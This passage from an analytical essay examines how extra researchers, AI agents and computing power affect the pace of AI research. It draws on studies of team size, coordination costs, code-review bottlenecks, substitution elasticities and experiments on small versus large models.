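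Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their formula is

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is computing power, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States, and A is general productivity here, not algorithmic efficiency. With these exponents, ten times the labour produces 6.3 times the output, while ten times the computing power produces only 1.6 times as much.

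The exponents come from official statistics on American companies that provide research and development services, not from data on AI. Pay makes up about 80% of the value these companies add. The study compared the formula with several measures of AI output, some going back five decades. These included papers, patents, chess ratings and an index built for the study from 8,858 combinations of an AI task and a dataset. The formula accounted for 93% of the variation in patents, 88% in papers, 73% in the index and 66% in image recognition.

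This is a good fit for such a simple formula, but it is weak evidence that the exponent on labour is 0.8. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, and raising it to the power of 0.2 makes output double every ten years, which is about how fast papers and patents grew. On these round figures, computing power accounts for all of the growth, leaving none to attribute to the growing number of computer scientists. Papers and patents were mostly above the formula's predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one, as one would expect if the predictions grow too fast.

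The computing data are rough as well. Douglas and Verstyuk measured all computing power in the United States and assumed that AI research used a constant share of it, though they acknowledge that the share has probably risen. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

The 0.8 measures the importance of labour relative to computing power, not λ. The model assumes that the two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both researchers and computers always doubles output, with no crowding. That output is largely papers and patents rather than growth in efficiency. For a frontier laboratory, a labour share of 25% to 41% is more believable, because it comes from the budget of one. If the exponent on both inputs together is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, ten times the researchers would triple the pace with a labour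 share of 80%, but raise it by only about 60% with a share of a third.

Even a perfectly measured labour share would not determine λ, because it fixes only the ratio between the exponents on labour and computing power, not their size. With a labour share of a third and an r of 1, the exponent on researchers would be 0.2 if β is 0.6, or 0.4 if β is 1.2. Ten times as many researchers would then multiply the pace by 1.6 or 2.5, respectively.

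### What would isolate λ

The most direct way to find λ would be to change the number of researchers while keeping their computing power fixed. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised experiment, in which the number of people on a project would not depend on its computing power or on how promising managers think it is. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly varying only the researchers' computing budgets, which would show how much computing power matters but not what happens when a laboratory adds people.

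Experiments on separate teams would probably overestimate λ for a whole laboratory. If one team out of fifty doubles in size, its new members can take ideas that nobody else is working on. If all fifty teams double, they are much more likely to duplicate one another's work. A trial would have to include large groups to detect this duplication, which is one reason it would be so expensive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey of research managers as a cheaper alternative. It would cover the whole laboratory, and its answers are easy to convert into exponents. Suppose a manager expects progress to be 20% faster with twice the researchers, 30% faster with twice the computing power and 56% faster with twice as much of both. The exponent on researchers is log₂(1.2), or 0.26, and the exponent on computing power is log₂(1.3), or 0.38. They add up to 0.64, which matches the manager's answer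 about doubling both, since log₂(1.56) is also 0.64.

The answer about doubling both is therefore a check on whether a constant exponent on researchers is reasonable. If the manager expected an 80% gain from doubling both, each input would be limiting the benefit of adding more of the other. A constant exponent would then be misleading, because each further doubling of staff without more computers would help less than the one before.

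Managers should be asked about the first few months after the change, because over several years the extra discoveries would make later ones harder, and the managers' answers would mix λ with β. Managers have experience of doubling a workforce, but not of multiplying it by a hundred.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring laboratories to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. These reports would improve estimates of r and of the weight of labour, but λ would remain unknown as long as all the inputs kept growing smoothly together.

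Monthly records around a sudden change in hiring or computing power would be more useful. For example, a laboratory might freeze hiring for financial reasons while its computing power kept growing, or a delayed shipment of chips might leave a growing staff with the same computers for half a year. The change would need a cause unrelated to how promising the research looked. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence of this kind on Stockfish but found no suitable one.

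Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the randomised experiment with AI agents instead of people, which is cheaper. A laboratory can give a randomly chosen project a hundred times as many agents, whereas it can't hire a hundred times its staff for a trial. The result would apply to agents rather than people, but forecasters expect that much growth only in the number of agents.

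## Why large teams lose time to coordination

Duplicated work is one reason why λ is below 1, and it would happen even if no researchers worked together. Researchers who do work together also lose time to coordination, because they have to tell each other what they are doing, train new staff, check each other's work and combine the results.

Adding a researcher can slow a team down if coordinating with the new person takes more of the others' time than he or she adds. Duplication, at worst, makes the extra researcher useless. The standard equation can't represent a slowdown from coordination, because in it more researchers always mean faster progress as long as λ is positive.

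### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Someone has to divide up the work again, experienced staff have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more people to talk to.

Suppose ten programmers have four weeks of work left, and their manager adds five more people. Each newcomer produces nothing for the first four weeks and takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. During those weeks the team does the work of 7.5 people, so it completes 30 of the remaining 40 person-weeks. All fifteen then need another two-thirds of a week to finish, so the project ends later than it would have without the newcomers. Adding them saves time only if the original team has more than six weeks of work left.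 With ten weeks left, they would save more than a week.

AI research has no final deadline, so Brooks's law in its strict form applies mainly to the last months before a laboratory releases a model. But a fast-growing laboratory is always training newcomers. If its staff triple every year and nobody leaves, two-thirds of them have been there for less than a year. While it is growing, the laboratory probably makes slower progress than the same number of people could once they had settled in.

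Communication still takes time after newcomers have settled in. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500. Growing from 10 people to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number of pairs by about 11,000.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that talking to each colleague. In a team of ten, each person spends 4.5 hours talking, and the team gets as much done as 8.9 people who never had to talk. A team of 40 gets as much done as 20.5 such people. Quadrupling the team therefore multiplies its output by 2.3, as if λ were 0.6. Beyond about 40 people, adding more reduces the total output, and a team of 80 gets as much done as one person working alone.

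### How organisations avoid most of the conversations

Companies divide employees into teams so that they don't all have to talk to each other every week. A company with 1,000 employees could form 100 teams of ten, have the 100 team leaders meet in groups of ten, and have one leader from each group join a top group of ten. Only 4,995 pairs of people would then need to talk regularly, which is 1% of the 499,500 possible pairs. A team member who isn't a leader would talk regularly with nine people instead of 999.

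Information travels slowly through a hierarchy. A question from someone on one team to someone on a distant team may have to pass through five conversations, going up one side of the hierarchy and down the other. If each conversation takes a day to arrange, the question and its answer take two working weeks. People can go around the hierarchy, but each shortcut adds back one of the communication links that the company was trying to remove.

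Companies can divide the work so that people have less to discuss. In modular software, each part has agreed inputs and outputs, so a programmer can rewrite one part without knowing how the others work. Work on the chess program Stockfish also needs little discussion, because test games show whether a change makes the program stronger.

An AI laboratory can divide some of its work in the same way. The people who collect training data don't need to know much about the code that moves numbers between chips. But many changes end up in the same training run, where they can interfere with each other. For example, a new mixture of data may help under the old training method and hurt under a new one. Ten changes form 45 pairs, just as ten people do, and someone has to find out which changes work together.

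Studies of software teams mostly support Brooks's view that output per person falls as teams grow. In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer found this pattern in 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers. Output per person fell more in projects where the network of developers editing the same files grew faster, which suggests that overlapping work was part of the cause. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi had reported in 2014 that output per developer instead rose during bursts of activity that involved more people. But a burst may attract developers rather than result from their arrival, so these bursts are weak evidence that larger teams are more productive.

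A team's total output can rise even when output per person falls. If a project doubles its developers and each gets 80% as much done as before, total output rises by 60%. Brooks's law describes the more extreme case in which total output falls. That should be rare in a well-organised laboratory that adds people gradually.

### Whether research leaders add to each other

Hierarchies make the time of the people in charge scarce. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory with one leader, whose judgement every project needs, and staff who carry out the work. The leader divides his or her attention among the projects in proportion to their size, which gives

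output = C^(1−a) · X^a

C is the leader's ability, X is the total amount of work the staff carry out, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. When a is 0.6, Fourie's benchmark value, ten times the work produces only four times the output, because each project gets a tenth as much attention. Fourie assumes this value rather than estimating it, and also considers values from 0.4 to 0.8.

Ten such laboratories, each with its own leader, would produce ten times as much as one. A large laboratory might therefore avoid the loss by hiring research leaders in proportion to its staff, but this works only if each leader's results add to those of the others.

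Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that researchers mostly don't "stack" in alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. By his definition, researchers stack if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each person capable of leading alignment research starts a new programme and hardly speeds up the existing ones. He thinks assistants and operational support could make one leader about twice as fast. He has tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, but none worked.

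In a deliberately crude example, Soares imagines that every research programme would succeed, but only after 30 years, so the problem would take 30 years to solve however many programmes there were. He accepts that real programmes differ in length, so extra ones help a little. Suppose that all programmes start together and each takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One programme takes 30 years on average, while the quickest of four takes 18. Quadrupling the number of programmes therefore saves 40% of the time, rather than the 75% it would save if time fell in proportion to their number, and no number of programmes could bring the time below ten years.

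This argument depends on the leaders having separate programmes that can't use each other's results. Soares thinks they do because there are so many possible approaches, and because the few people with a promising intuition about one rarely share it with anyone else. His evidence is his own experience of a small field, and another field could be quite different.

Work on frontier models probably combines much better, because staff work on the same system and can often measure whether a change has improved it. If ten teams each find a way to cut the training computation by 10%, and the changes don't interfere, the laboratory needs only about 35% of the original computation. A single team would have to make all ten discoveries itself. Soares's picture may still fit the search for a completely new design. That exception is significant because Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the past gain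 in efficiency to a few major inventions.

### Do large teams find fewer new ideas?

A laboratory that grows by enlarging its teams could produce more and still miss the most important inventions if large teams are good at improving existing designs but bad at finding new ones. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) looked for this pattern in more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019, which covers 44 million papers, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*.

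They measured how far a piece of work replaced the work it was based on. For a paper, the disruption index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, D is 0.2. A paper scores 1 if all of these later papers cite it without its references, and −1 if they all cite it with at least one of them.

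As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Some of this is because small teams choose different subjects. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers the same scientists wrote in teams of different sizes and controlled for the papers' content.

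The result held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, because researchers there publish mainly at conferences and the data on papers covered only journals. AI is one of these fields, so the findings on papers are weak evidence about AI research even if the index is sound.

Critics doubt that large teams' lower scores on the disruption index (D) mean their work is less original. When a paper has a long list of references, a later paper that cites it is more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers D. Large teams tend to cite more references, so their papers would score lower even if they were just as original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*) analysed 7.8 million articles and accounted for the length of each reference list. The remaining effect of team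 size was very small and changed from negative to positive at about eight authors. They also object that Wu and colleagues mostly compared papers by rank. Most scores are close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can make a large difference in rank.

One of the original researchers and two colleagues replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They point out that Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication, while papers by small teams often take longer to attract attention. When Lin, Li and Wu used the same statistical model but counted citations for ten years or more, they again found that larger teams were less disruptive.

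The latest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), contradicts earlier findings that larger teams are less disruptive. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

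Huang and Xie tested the new index on 1,469 papers that experts had singled out, for example with a Nobel Prize. Depending on the set of papers, the new index ranks one of these above an ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% for the old index. However, the new index also rises when a paper gets many more citations than its references do. Prize-winning papers get many citations, so this test can't fully separate originality from fame.

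The finding that small teams are more disruptive is therefore no longer a safe basis for deciding how to organise research. The opposite isn't clearly true either, since Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive, and their results don't cover patents or software. Either way, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers can run a hundred small teams instead of one large one, and the disadvantages of large teams would then limit its growth much less.

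### Where extra output gets stuck

With AI coding tools, people have recently been able to produce more work than their colleagues can keep up with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

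By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The study's main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two alternative methods give increases of only 14% and 18%, but He and colleagues think these are too low because the benefit grows with use. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

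The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

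The company reached its target partly by checking less of the work itself. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly. But that measure misses faults that take a long time to appear, and a company that has stopped reading its own code may find them harder to fix.

Human review has held up better in open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects by 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI involvement, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI involvement, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

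After a change is merged, more work remains before users get a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer a year earlier. The table shows how many times as much the adopters produced at each stage, about half a year after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

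| Stage of production | With autocomplete only | With autocomplete and AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3× | 17.3× |
| Commits | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.1× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.1× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that each stage still needs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start with equal weight at some stage, doubling AI output while human effort stays the same raises that stage's result by 21%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. This is similar to Amdahl's law, with human effort as the serial part.

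AI agents also tend to write longer code for the same task, which would explain part of the huge increase in lines of code. Longer code can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits, unless the commits also contained less useful work. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

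A researcher may write a program for one experiment and throw it away the next day, so nobody needs to review or release it as they would commercial software. Extra code of this kind should face fewer delays than extra changes to the main training code, where a hidden mistake could spoil a run that takes months.

New hires can review each other's work once they know the system, but adding AI agents gives a laboratory more code to review without adding human reviewers. Liang concludes from his model that the best size for a human team shrinks as agents improve, because each person produces more for the others to keep up with. But Fourie tracked 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors through 2025, though coding agents only became popular at the end of that period.

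### Team sizes behind frontier models

Small teams have built models that compete with those from much larger teams. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Both groups built on the Transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

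The difference in author counts doesn't show that the other 2,800 people at Google added nothing. Companies have different rules about whom to credit, and a list of names doesn't show how long each person worked on the model. DeepSeek-V3 also handled only text, while Google's report covered a family of models that handled images, audio and video as well. Computing power and borrowed ideas also affect how good a model is, and a small team can save a lot of work by starting from what larger teams have published.

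Even a perfect comparison of two finished models would show how good they were, not how fast they were improving. With 15 times the researchers, a laboratory should progress about 3 times as fast if λ is 0.4, and 7.6 times as fast if λ is 0.75. Judging which value is closer to the truth would require knowing where each team started and how long it took. DeepSeek is also a well-known example because it succeeded. Many teams of 200 have never produced a leading model, and a fair test of small teams would have to count them.

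## Whether extra researchers help without extra computing power

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it by training a model. Researchers can predict only poorly from theory which changes will work, so laboratories try many variations, and each trial occupies computer chips for hours, days or weeks. Even if researchers never had to coordinate with each other, they would still have to share the chips.

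Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, and a typical experiment needs 100 chips for a day. The laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a day, or one per researcher. If it hires 9,000 more researchers and buys no chips, it can still run only 1,000 a day. Each researcher can then run one typical experiment every ten days, or a daily experiment on 10 chips. The new researchers speed up progress only if they make the experiments more informative, or if the laboratory can learn as much from smaller ones.

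Hiring more people has not so far reduced the computing power available per researcher, because laboratories have bought chips faster than they have hired. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, while its hiring plan would less than double its staff. AI agents, however, run on chips themselves, so a laboratory that adds agents without buying chips has to take computing power away from its experiments or its customers.

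### How much computing power goes to experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of this paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went mainly to experiments, which here include producing artificial training data and training models that were never released.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter of the year. The cost of the final runs is a rougher estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the total, so most of the money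 very likely went elsewhere.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments as jobs fail and people stop to debug.

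A laboratory that spends nine times as much on experiments as on its final products evidently needs experiments as well as thought. But it may spend that much because computing power is a cheap substitute for thought. A researcher who isn't sure which of twenty settings is best can try all twenty instead of working it out. In that case, more careful thinking might replace some of the experiments, and extra researchers would then be useful even without extra computing power.

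### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists usually build it into a formula called the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As before, R is the combined research input, L is labour, C is experiment compute and α is the weight of labour. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually stops helping. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Davidson and Houlden's formula, which multiplies the two inputs, is the case where σ is 1.

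Suppose a laboratory gives both inputs equal weight (α = 0.5) and starts with L = C = 1, so that R = 1. Its labour then rises tenfold while its computing power stays the same. If the two are substitutes with σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and

R = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √1)² ≈ 4.3

If they are strong complements with σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

R = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

Most of the 0.55 comes from the unchanged computing power. Even unlimited labour would only reduce it to 0.5, so R could never exceed 2. If λ is below 1, the pace of progress rises by a factor of less than R. With λ = 0.6, it would rise 2.4-fold for substitutes and 1.4-fold for complements.

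| σ | R with 2× the labour | 10× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When a laboratory doubles its staff, the rows of the table give similar results, but with a thousand times the labour they differ by a factor of more than 100. It is therefore hard to estimate σ from data on ordinary hiring, although forecasts about AI agents depend heavily on it.

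Estimates from other industries have the same weakness. One for American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which would limit the gain in AI research to about sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that such studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, but forecasters extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments that need less computing power, and a washing machine factory has no equivalent. Forethought considers a limit below tenfold implausible and thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. That range is an informed guess based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

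### An attempt to measure σ at AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's laboratory DeepMind between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. A laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible should respond according to

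log(C/L) = σ · log(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computing power. If wages rise tenfold relative to that price, a σ of 0.5 means that the laboratory will use about three times as much computing power per employee. With a σ of 2.58, it will use about 380 times as much.

The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes. At that value, ten times the labour would raise R 4.6-fold in the worked example.

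But laboratories may have bought all those chips because their experiments had to grow, rather than because chips were replacing people. An experiment on a tiny model may say little about a model a million times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, instead of the raw amount of computing power:

E = x · C/T

T is the computing power used to train the laboratory's finished models. The factor x depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict full-size results. If a run one-thousandth of full size predicts them accurately enough, x is 1,000.

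This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a laboratory with ten times the staff would achieve nothing extra unless it could also run more near-frontier experiments.

Both results reflect the shrinking share of research costs that went to wages. Chips got cheaper, so laboratories that spent a growing share of their budgets on them must have been using them to replace something else. Near-frontier experiments, however, got more expensive even compared with wages, and laboratories that still spent a growing share on them probably couldn't do without them.

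Random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two estimates' ranges don't overlap. After allowing for guesswork in the data, the two-standard-error range is 1.3 to 3.9 for raw computing power and goes no higher than 0.74 for near-frontier experiments. Which result applies depends on whether researchers need raw computing power or near-frontier experiments, and the data can't show which they need.

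The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power at every laboratory, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also fixes C/T at one third, so the number of near-frontier experiments can't vary in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their second equation accounts for 98% of the variation, but that is weak evidence for it because it largely compares training computing power with a third of itself.

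Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The data for raw computing power are somewhat better. But if raw computing power were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the adjustment changed it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive because of the quality of the data and because it is still unclear whether laboratories need more experiment compute as their training runs grow. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI systems and experiments, since it depends on how much better research gets when the researchers are more intelligent.

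The answer matters a great deal for the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and computing power are complements, the loop can speed up on a fixed stock of chips only if each advance makes the next one easier (β below 0). They consider that condition fairly implausible.

### What AI researchers expect

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined replacing each member of staff with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would increase research labour 900-fold. The copies had their own computing power, and the computing power available for experiments kept growing as usual.

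Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queued, so extra labour would not make an enormous difference. The five guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times the normal pace, but stressed their uncertainty.

With equal weights, the CES formula gives a 30-fold increase in R for 900 times the labour if σ is 1, and a twofold increase if σ is 0.5. The guesses from the interviews may therefore suggest that labour and computing power are complements, but crowding could also explain them, since a 30-fold increase in R speeds up progress less than eightfold if λ is 0.6. The interviews are better evidence that a laboratory would fall far short of 900 times the pace than evidence of why it would.

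The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional networks and thought the group was most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were in common use.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations in August and September 2025. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a limiting factor, and five mentioned data. The interviewers asked about constraints in general, so the 14 who didn't mention computing power may still have considered it a constraint. The 11 who did disagreed about how serious it was. Some expected engineers to solve the problem by building more, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

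Two people in this group thought that AI systems would have little trouble producing ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. If they are right, adding many AI researchers would increase the demand for experiments, because laboratories use experiments to find out which ideas are good.

### Getting more from the same machines

Extra staff could watch experiments more closely and choose them better. Suppose nine out of ten experiments fail, and staff can stop each failure after a quarter of its planned time. The average experiment then uses 32.5% as much computing power as before (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), so the same chips can run about three times as many. If staff also choose better ideas, so that one in four succeeds instead of one in ten, the laboratory gets almost six times as many successes as it did originally.

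These gains have a limit. In this example, a laboratory whose experiments all succeeded would have ten times as many successes, and would need more chips to get any more. The five researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how close laboratories already are to such a limit. One argued that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments, and that noisy results make it impossible to choose much better. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case better choices would help a lot.

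A laboratory could use more people on the same chips if it ran smaller experiments. Several interviewees said that small experiments are usually limited by the time needed to write the code rather than to run it. Extra programmers, human or AI, could therefore run many more small experiments with little extra computing power. They could also do more of the work that needs few chips, such as writing better instructions for a finished model. One interviewee thought that fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model to a particular task, is limited more by talent than by computing power.

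Experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve, so researchers can run more of them without more chips. Forethought points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If efficiency triples every year, a test that needs 900 chips today will need 100 in two years.

This helps less if researchers need to experiment on models close to the frontier. Better algorithms let a laboratory get more out of both its experiments and its final training runs. If it uses the gain to build better final models, its experiments have to use better models too, and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments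 than before, yet algorithms have kept improving.

The reply is a strong argument against the idea that only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker if much of the measured improvement in algorithms came from applying them in larger training runs, since that improvement would have continued even if researchers had discovered less. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that an experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small for a leading laboratory but far larger than anyone could run a few years ago, and it may be large enough to show which ideas will work at full size.

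### Do findings from small models hold for large ones?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide advances in language models into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help about as much in a small training run as in a large one. Compute-dependent advances help in a large run but have little effect, or even do harm, in a small one. The team, from the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, tested several techniques on two sizes of a small language model.

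Three compute-independent techniques together cut the computation the model needed to reach the same quality by a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. The evidence for large models comes from published results, which suggest that the Transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 20 to 50.

Josephson, who worked on the study, concludes that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99% of the gains so far, and that researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and confirm them. If so, extra researchers without extra computing power would mostly find minor improvements.

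But Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may often use small experiments to discover compute-dependent advances, which pay off in large runs. For example, the larger Transformer in the original 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations to train, and it matched a rival system that had used around 50 times as many. At the speeds that Denain and Wu assume, one modern chip could repeat that training run in about a day. A laboratory with 100,000 chips could therefore run thousands of tests of that size, and would need many people to think of things to test. It is unclear whether such small tests would still reveal the next Transformer, because today's models are so much larger.

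The XLab study is limited evidence because its larger model had about 165 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The study also covered only pre-training. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, often involve many experiments on smaller models, so extra researchers might be more useful there.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements carry over from small models to larger ones. They compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four improvements made since 2017, and the modern version's advantage stayed about the same as the models grew. But most improvements of this kind saved less than half of the computation.

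The benefits of the changes also overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separate benefits of all the changes, including the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but combining them produced only a 7.9-fold gain. If a laboratory puts ten people on ten separate improvements and tests each one alone, it will probably overestimate their combined benefit.

In the team's reconstruction, progress up to 2023 made training about 3,360 times as efficient at the scale of that year's models. Switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else combined contributed a factor of about 2.6. The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments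 had 29 million parameters.

If most future gains are like the small improvements, a laboratory can find them with experiments that need little computing power. More staff will find more of them, but each will help only a little, and some will overlap. If most gains are like the Transformer, a laboratory will get much of the benefit only when it buys more chips. With ten times the staff and the same chips, it might make better discoveries than before but be unable to use them fully.

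Extra staff could still help find such discoveries early by testing each idea at several small sizes and looking at the trend. Gundlach and colleagues did this with the Transformer and could see its growing advantage over the LSTM in small models, before anyone needed to pay for a large run.

Trends from small models can also mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers use most of any extra computing power to make models larger, rather than to train them on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues published a corrected rule in 2022, and later work traced the original mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had studied. The two rules give nearly the same results at those sizes but differ more and more as models get larger. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved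 GPT-2. A laboratory that hires people to run thousands of small experiments therefore still needs some large ones to check the results, and how many it can run depends on its chips.

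## More workers compared with faster workers

A laboratory that uses AI agents can choose between more workers and faster ones, because the same chips can run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies quickly. With human researchers, it can hire more people but not people who think ten times as fast. The better choice depends on how much time a researcher spends thinking and how much waiting for experiments.

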